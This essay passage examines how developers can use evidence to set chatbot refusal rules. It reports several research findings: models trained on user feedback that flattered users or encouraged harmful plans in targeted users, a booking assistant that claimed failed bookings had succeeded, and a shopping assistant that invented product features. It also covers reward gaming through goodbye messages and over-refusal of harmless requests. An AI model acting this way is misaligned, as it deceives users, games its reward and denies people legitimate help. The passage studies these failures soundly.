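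A perfect survey of refused users would not change the rule by itself, because even if it showed that refusing harms 4 people in 10,000, the average estimate would still slightly favour refusing. Using the study and the survey together would prevent 18 injuries a year on average. The survey could easily matter more with different numbers, but a developer should do this calculation before asking thousands of people about their health.

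These values are upper limits, because real studies are imprecise and their results stop applying when the model changes. Studies can also do harm. The randomised test described earlier would have caused about 18 injuries, which outweighs a year's benefit here. Poison centres' records of people who took the same combinations on advice from other sources would be less precise but would put nobody at extra risk.

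### Partial answers

The developer can also choose a response between a full answer and a refusal. OpenAI's method of *safe completions*, described earlier, trains a model to answer directly, give general guidance that leaves out the dangerous details, or decline with a reason and a safer alternative. The reward for helpfulness also counts indirect help, such as serving the user's underlying goal without doing exactly what she asked.

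For Maria, a partial answer could warn that some painkillers are dangerous with lithium, ask which one she has, and tell her to check with a pharmacist before taking it. Suppose such answers harm between 0.5 and 3 people in 10,000 and have a benefit of 0.1 to 0.5. Compared with refusing, their net effect is between −1.9 and +4. The best case is the same as for a full answer, and the worst case is much less severe. A developer could also test partial answers more easily, because it could randomise between two responses its policy already allows.

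Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained on safe completions with an otherwise identical model trained to refuse. Outside reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy judged both models' responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time.

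The failures also became less severe. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and, as in the other tests of these models, nobody acted on the responses.

Partial answers can fail in ways that refusals don't. Maria might read a warning about "some painkillers" as permission to take hers, and a determined person could combine several partial answers into a complete one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative. It leaves the model's decision to refuse unchanged but steers the refusal towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

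### Training directly on reactions

So far, people have weighed the evidence and then changed a rule. A developer could instead use the evidence directly in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write responses that score well. If the score depends on users' reactions, the model learns to write whatever gets the reactions that score well.

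On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The ratings probably contributed, but we don't know how much.

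Before OpenAI launched the update, a few expert testers said that the model felt "slightly" off. But the standard tests looked good, none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to block future launches over problems like sycophancy even when user metrics look good. In its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to an outcome than a click is, although someone can be satisfied for months with advice that is harming them.

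Meta ran a more controlled experiment with heart reactions, which users of its Meta AI chatbot leave on about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which messages would get hearts, then used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot. They tested the resulting versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

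| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 3 extra hearts per 10,000 messages. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who was still typing. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

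The prediction model also penalised valid refusals, because people rarely react positively to being refused. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to counteract the bias. A developer that trains on users' reactions will therefore push its model towards answering, whether or not the refusals prevented injuries.

### Learning whom to please

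In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on feedback from simulated users and showed that the models can learn harmful behaviour. When users rewarded encouragement, a model acting as a therapist learned to encourage drug use and violence. A booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded.

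In one version of the therapy test, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else. Mixing in standard safety training did little to stop this. Using another model to filter out harmful examples worked better in some settings, but the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected few problems.

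Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what can happen, not how often it does. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) later studied what happens when the model can't tell which users want flattery. The researchers varied the share of simulated users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. In half of the posts, other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

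For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the model sided with authors who were in the wrong 3 to 4 points more often. It could still distinguish these authors from the others as well as before, but it sided with everyone more readily. Asking for honesty hardly helped, as the model's siding with authors in the wrong rose by 11 points when they asked it to say if they were wrong, compared with 13 when they made no request. If refusals work the same way, a minority of users who reward a chatbot for breaking its rules could weaken those rules for everyone.

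Sycophancy also has sources other than feedback. *Preference training* teaches a model from examples of better and worse responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that people's preferences contain a bias towards agreement, which this training can strengthen. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models and found that most of it was there before preference training began. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons. But these models learned from fixed sets of examples, so the result doesn't show that training on live thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is safe.

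### Would training on outcomes be better?

Liang, Hu and colleagues' *RLHS* (2025) offers some support for using outcomes. They trained shopping assistants on ratings from a simulated customer. When the customer rated them right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. One assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customer gave the rating after learning how the purchase had turned out, both satisfaction and real value improved. The same held when human participants used the assistants.

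The outcomes in this training were also simulated, and a list of product features showed whether each purchase met the customer's needs. Maria's developer has no such list and would have to rely on reports. If people report harm after refusals less often than harm after answers, as in the earlier example, a model that lost points for each report could improve its score by refusing more. It could also learn to discourage users from reporting. A developer should therefore keep outcome reports out of the reward and use them to check models that it trained in other ways.

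### When anger at a refusal is justified

A developer that wants to train on reactions needs to separate people angry about a mistaken refusal from people angry about a correct one. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with conversations from WildChat. They had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, judge each user's satisfaction from their next message, then used about 186,000 of these judgements to train a *reward model*, which scores responses.

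For complaints, gpt-oss-120b also judged whether the user was objecting to a valid refusal. If so, the complaint no longer counted against the response. This changed only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the total, but it had a large effect on the smaller of the two reward models. On test prompts that called for a refusal, the model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. On harmless prompts, it preferred the helpful answer 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

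The correction was worthwhile on this test, since average accuracy on the two kinds of prompt rose from about 63% to 81%. But the new reward model would also teach a chatbot to refuse many harmless requests. A small number of labels changed both figures substantially, which suggests that a few mistakes by the judge would also have a large effect.

The judge is also a model reading a conversation, so it has no information about the outcome. If Maria complained about the refusal of her lithium question, gpt-oss-120b might reasonably classify caution about medicines as valid and discard her complaint, even if she had ended up in hospital. If the judge and the chatbot are cautious about the same topics, the judge will tend to discard the complaints that could have revealed the chatbot's mistakes.

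A developer could test the judge on refused users who had agreed to a follow-up survey. If users whose complaints the judge called unjustified came to harm as often as the others, the judge would be no help in finding harmful refusals. If they came to harm less often, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the survey couldn't show what would have happened if the chatbot had answered.

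### Changing one rule

A cautious developer could use each kind of evidence for the purpose it suits best. Suppose several users and a poison centre report that people fell ill after Claude refused to discuss common combinations of medicines. The reports are enough to suspect a problem but not to change the rule, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many people the refusals protected.

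The developer should next check the reports against a better sample, such as the random panel described earlier. The panel could show whether refused users often took the medicines without advice. Pharmacists could sort the refused questions by danger. If the ranges then clearly support answering some of them, as in the first row of the table above, the developer can change the rule for only those questions.

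A developer should make one change at a time. OpenAI combined several changes in its April update and could only tentatively identify which ones had caused the trouble. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows how much one small change can do. Kim and Kim removed stock phrases such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" from the examples used to teach a model to refuse, and kept only the explanations. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B then answered 71% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 39%. It still answered only 2% of harmful requests in one test, but in another the share rose from 2% to 6%. A developer that measured only mistaken refusals would have missed that increase.

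Before changing a refusal rule, the developer should write down which measures it will watch, including at least one that could show the change was a mistake, and what result would make it restore the old rule. Suppose it applies the new rule to a random half of users, and the model now answers 10,000 questions a month that it used to refuse. If answers are followed by injury as often as refusals were, 2 times in 10,000, there will be about 2 injuries a month. The developer might decide to restore the old rule if it finds 7 or more in any month.

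If the true rate were 2 in 10,000, this limit would cause a false alarm in about one month in 220. If the rate were 10 in 10,000, the limit would catch the problem in the first month 87% of the time. A rate of 5 in 10,000 would still be much worse than refusing, but the limit would catch it in the first month only about a quarter of the time. These figures also assume that the developer hears about every injury, so the developer can't rely on voluntary reports here either.

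Finally, the developer should publish its reasons, including the ranges it used, the value it placed on the benefit, and the result that would make it change the rule back. Pharmacists could then say that a range looks wrong, and users could object to the value placed on their time. The developer may have to leave out details that would help people get around its safeguards.

### Why catastrophes are different

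This procedure depends on seeing some harm and correcting the rule before much more occurs. It doesn't work for requests that could help someone kill thousands of people. Suppose that one in 100 million answers about dangerous pathogens led to an attack that killed 100,000 people. The expected harm would be 10 deaths per 10,000 answers. Yet after 10 million answers, there would still be a 90% chance that no attack had happened. The developer would need about 300 million answers without an attack to rule out a risk of that size with 95% confidence.

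The decision rule still applies, but the estimate of harm has to come from experts, tests of what the model can do, and attempts to get past its safeguards. OpenAI similarly says it tests extensively for known severe risks before launch, while real-world use helps it find subtler problems such as changes in tone.

Outcome evidence can still show what harm these refusals cause. A survey might find that a biology classifier often stops students from getting help with ordinary coursework. That would be a good reason to look for a way to exempt coursework, but it wouldn't be evidence that the dangerous material has become safer to release.

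### Who should decide for people who never used the chatbot?

Maria bears most of the risk of an answer about her own tablets, and the developer can ask her what she would prefer. When a chatbot helps a stalker, the victim gets no benefit and has no say. She can't click thumbs-down and may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Her injury counts as much as anyone else's under the decision rule, but user feedback doesn't include her.

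*Who's in Charge?* describes a milder version of the problem. In some conversations about relationships, Claude confidently described users' partners as "manipulative" or "toxic", and some users ended relationships based on its verdicts. Users tended to rate such conversations favourably, but their partners, whose side Claude never heard, could not rate them.

I think developers can reasonably set the rules for requests where the user bears nearly all the risk and understands it. When a request mainly puts others at risk, the developer has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from users who get answers and may pay nothing for the injuries. A public body could set the maximum acceptable risk for these requests after hearing from groups that represent likely victims and from people who need the information for their work. The developer would then choose how to stay within that limit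 and give the body its evidence.

A public body would be biased too. People would blame it for an attack that followed an answer, but hardly anyone would blame it for a vaccine that arrived late because a chatbot refused to help a researcher. It could reduce this bias by publishing, next to each limit, its estimate of the harm the resulting refusals would cause.
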